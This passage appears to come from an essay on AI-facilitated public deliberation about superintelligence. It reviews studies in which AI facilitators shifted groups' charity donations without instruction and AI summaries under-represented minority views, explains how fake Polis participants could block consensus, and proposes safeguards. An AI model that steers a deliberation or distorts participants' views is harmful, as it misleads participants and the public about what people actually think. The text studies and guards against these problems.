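Polis gives organisers similar power over the statements. They wrote a median of 23 statements before opening a conversation. In the conversations Gelauff could classify, they rejected about 45% of participants' statements. Some of the rejected statements were presumably spam or duplicates, but Polis doesn't tell participants whether theirs was rejected.

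The clearest evidence of steering by an AI facilitator comes from *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), in which groups of three discussed how to divide real donations among charities. In the larger of the paper's two studies, with 675 people, each group held one discussion without a facilitator and two with different AI facilitators.

People gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with one AI facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the other. Nobody had told either facilitator to disfavour the charity. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators repeated unusual proposals in their summaries, which made those proposals seem more reasonable. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so somebody should repeat it, but the shifts were large enough to affect where the money went.

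The AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, yet most people preferred having one. Participants often said AI made the discussion more inclusive, although it didn't make their contributions more equal. A developer could therefore truthfully report that participants liked its facilitator and felt heard, even if the facilitator had steered them.

AI summaries can distort the result of a deliberation. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summarising people's opinions. The summaries represented people less well if they thought they were in a minority. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs but only about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. Another AI model gave these scores, and it agreed only moderately with human raters.

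The Habermas Machine did better at representing minority opinions. In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Its opinions had a weight of 29% in the machine's first statements and 36% in the statements revised after participants' critiques. Letting people object to a summary therefore seems to give minority opinions more weight.

A model's biases are harder to correct. Human moderators are biased too, but their biases vary from one moderator to another. If half of 1,000 human moderators push their groups 4 points towards superintelligence and half push 4 points away, average support doesn't change, whereas one AI model that moderates all 1,000 groups and pushes each 4 points in favour raises it by 4 points. Models that overestimate the pay in AI jobs could plausibly overrate AI in a discussion as well.

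Polis is particularly vulnerable to fake participants because it usually recognises people by a browser cookie, so someone who deletes the cookie can count as a new person. A few dozen fake participants who all voted the same way might form their own group on the map. Since common ground requires support from every group, this group could block statements that nearly all the real participants accept.

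Real participants may also be unrepresentative. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) describes a survey experiment that randomly attributed tasks such as moderation and fact-checking to AI or to humans. People, especially AI sceptics, were less willing to take part when AI did these tasks. Suppose 40% of the public supports superintelligence and 60% opposes it. If half of the invited supporters attend but only 30% of the invited opponents do, supporters will make up 53% of the participants. Organisers could correct for this by recruiting by initial views or by offering sessions with a human moderator.

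### When a developer runs the exercise

AI developers have already paid for public input on AI. In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI program offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project used Polis to ask roughly 1,000 US adults for principles to guide a language model. According to *Beyond Polarization* (2026), Meta's Community Forums use the Stanford platform, and the 2023 forum was about generative AI.

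The case for these exercises is that the companies would otherwise have made these decisions on their own. Developers know which rules they can put into practice, and they can test whether a model trained on the public's principles follows them. They also worked with outsiders, who had reputations to protect. Developers sometimes publish unwelcome results, too. All five researchers on the charity study worked at Google DeepMind, and their paper reported findings unfavorable to AI facilitators.

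These are good arguments when the question is how a chatbot should behave. A company can usually accept any sensible answer, so it has little reason to rig the exercise. It has far more at stake when the question is whether it may build superintelligence. The three projects mainly asked how AI should behave, and people who help write rules for a technology haven't agreed that anyone should build it. A developer could still present their participation as public support.

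AI developers also supply much of the evidence that AI-run deliberation works. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested the Habermas Machine and the reflection chatbot, and Microsoft Research ran the experiment on choosing a city. The results may still be right, but before a government relies on them, universities with no stake in the outcome should repeat the main trials.

### Which safeguards would work?

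The operator and its budget should be independent of developers. It would probably still need a developer's model, but it could choose one that it can run on its own computers, such as the open model Li and colleagues used. The developer then couldn't change the model halfway through or read the discussions, although any bias from training would remain.

Publishing the tool's instructions would expose deliberate steering. *Democratic AI is Possible* proposes a "democratic system card", a public description of how a tool works, what it tells participants and how people oversee it. But publishing instructions doesn't expose every effect a tool has. The facilitators' instructions in the charity experiment are public, and reading them would not have revealed that the women's charity would lose money.

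Operators could also give the same opinions to several models and compare the summaries. If one model leaves out the risk of losing control and the others include it, a person can investigate. This would miss any fault the models share, and all 18 models in the summary study represented self-described minorities less well. Changing how the models summarise may help more with some faults. For example, AI summaries of parliamentary debates can under-represent speakers because of when they spoke, and *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that summarising in stages reduced this problem.

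Comparing the AI's work with people's can reveal faults that the models share. The operator could have people write some of the summaries and ask participants, without saying who wrote which, how well each represents their views. It could also assign human moderators to a random fifth of the groups. If support for superintelligence rises by 3 points in those groups and by 9 in the AI-moderated ones, the AI probably accounts for most of the difference, and the operator shouldn't present the 9-point rise as the public's considered opinion. Human moderators aren't a perfect standard, but a large gap would be a reason to stop and look for the cause.

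Researchers have also tried to guarantee fair representation mathematically. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), an AI model writes a short list of statements to represent a population. If the list has five statements for 100 people, each should represent about 20 of them. The rule forbids a list that leaves 20 people all poorly represented when a single statement would have suited them all. This prevents a minority of that size from being left out of the list in favor of the majority, but it doesn't protect a group of 19.

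The proof assumes that the AI model can predict perfectly how much a given person would agree with a statement and which new statement would win the most support from a group. No real model can do this. *Generative Social Choice* (2025), a follow-up, describes a working version that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o for both tasks and acknowledges the model's limitations. If OpenAI were seeking permission to build superintelligence, the guarantee would depend on its own model's estimates of what people think.

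The Habermas Machine has the same weakness when it predicts people's rankings, but its participants then rank the winning drafts themselves. A referendum commission could add a similar step to generative social choice by asking people to rate the final statements and checking the model's predictions against their answers. The commission should also let people propose their own statements, because otherwise they could only choose among the ones the model wrote.
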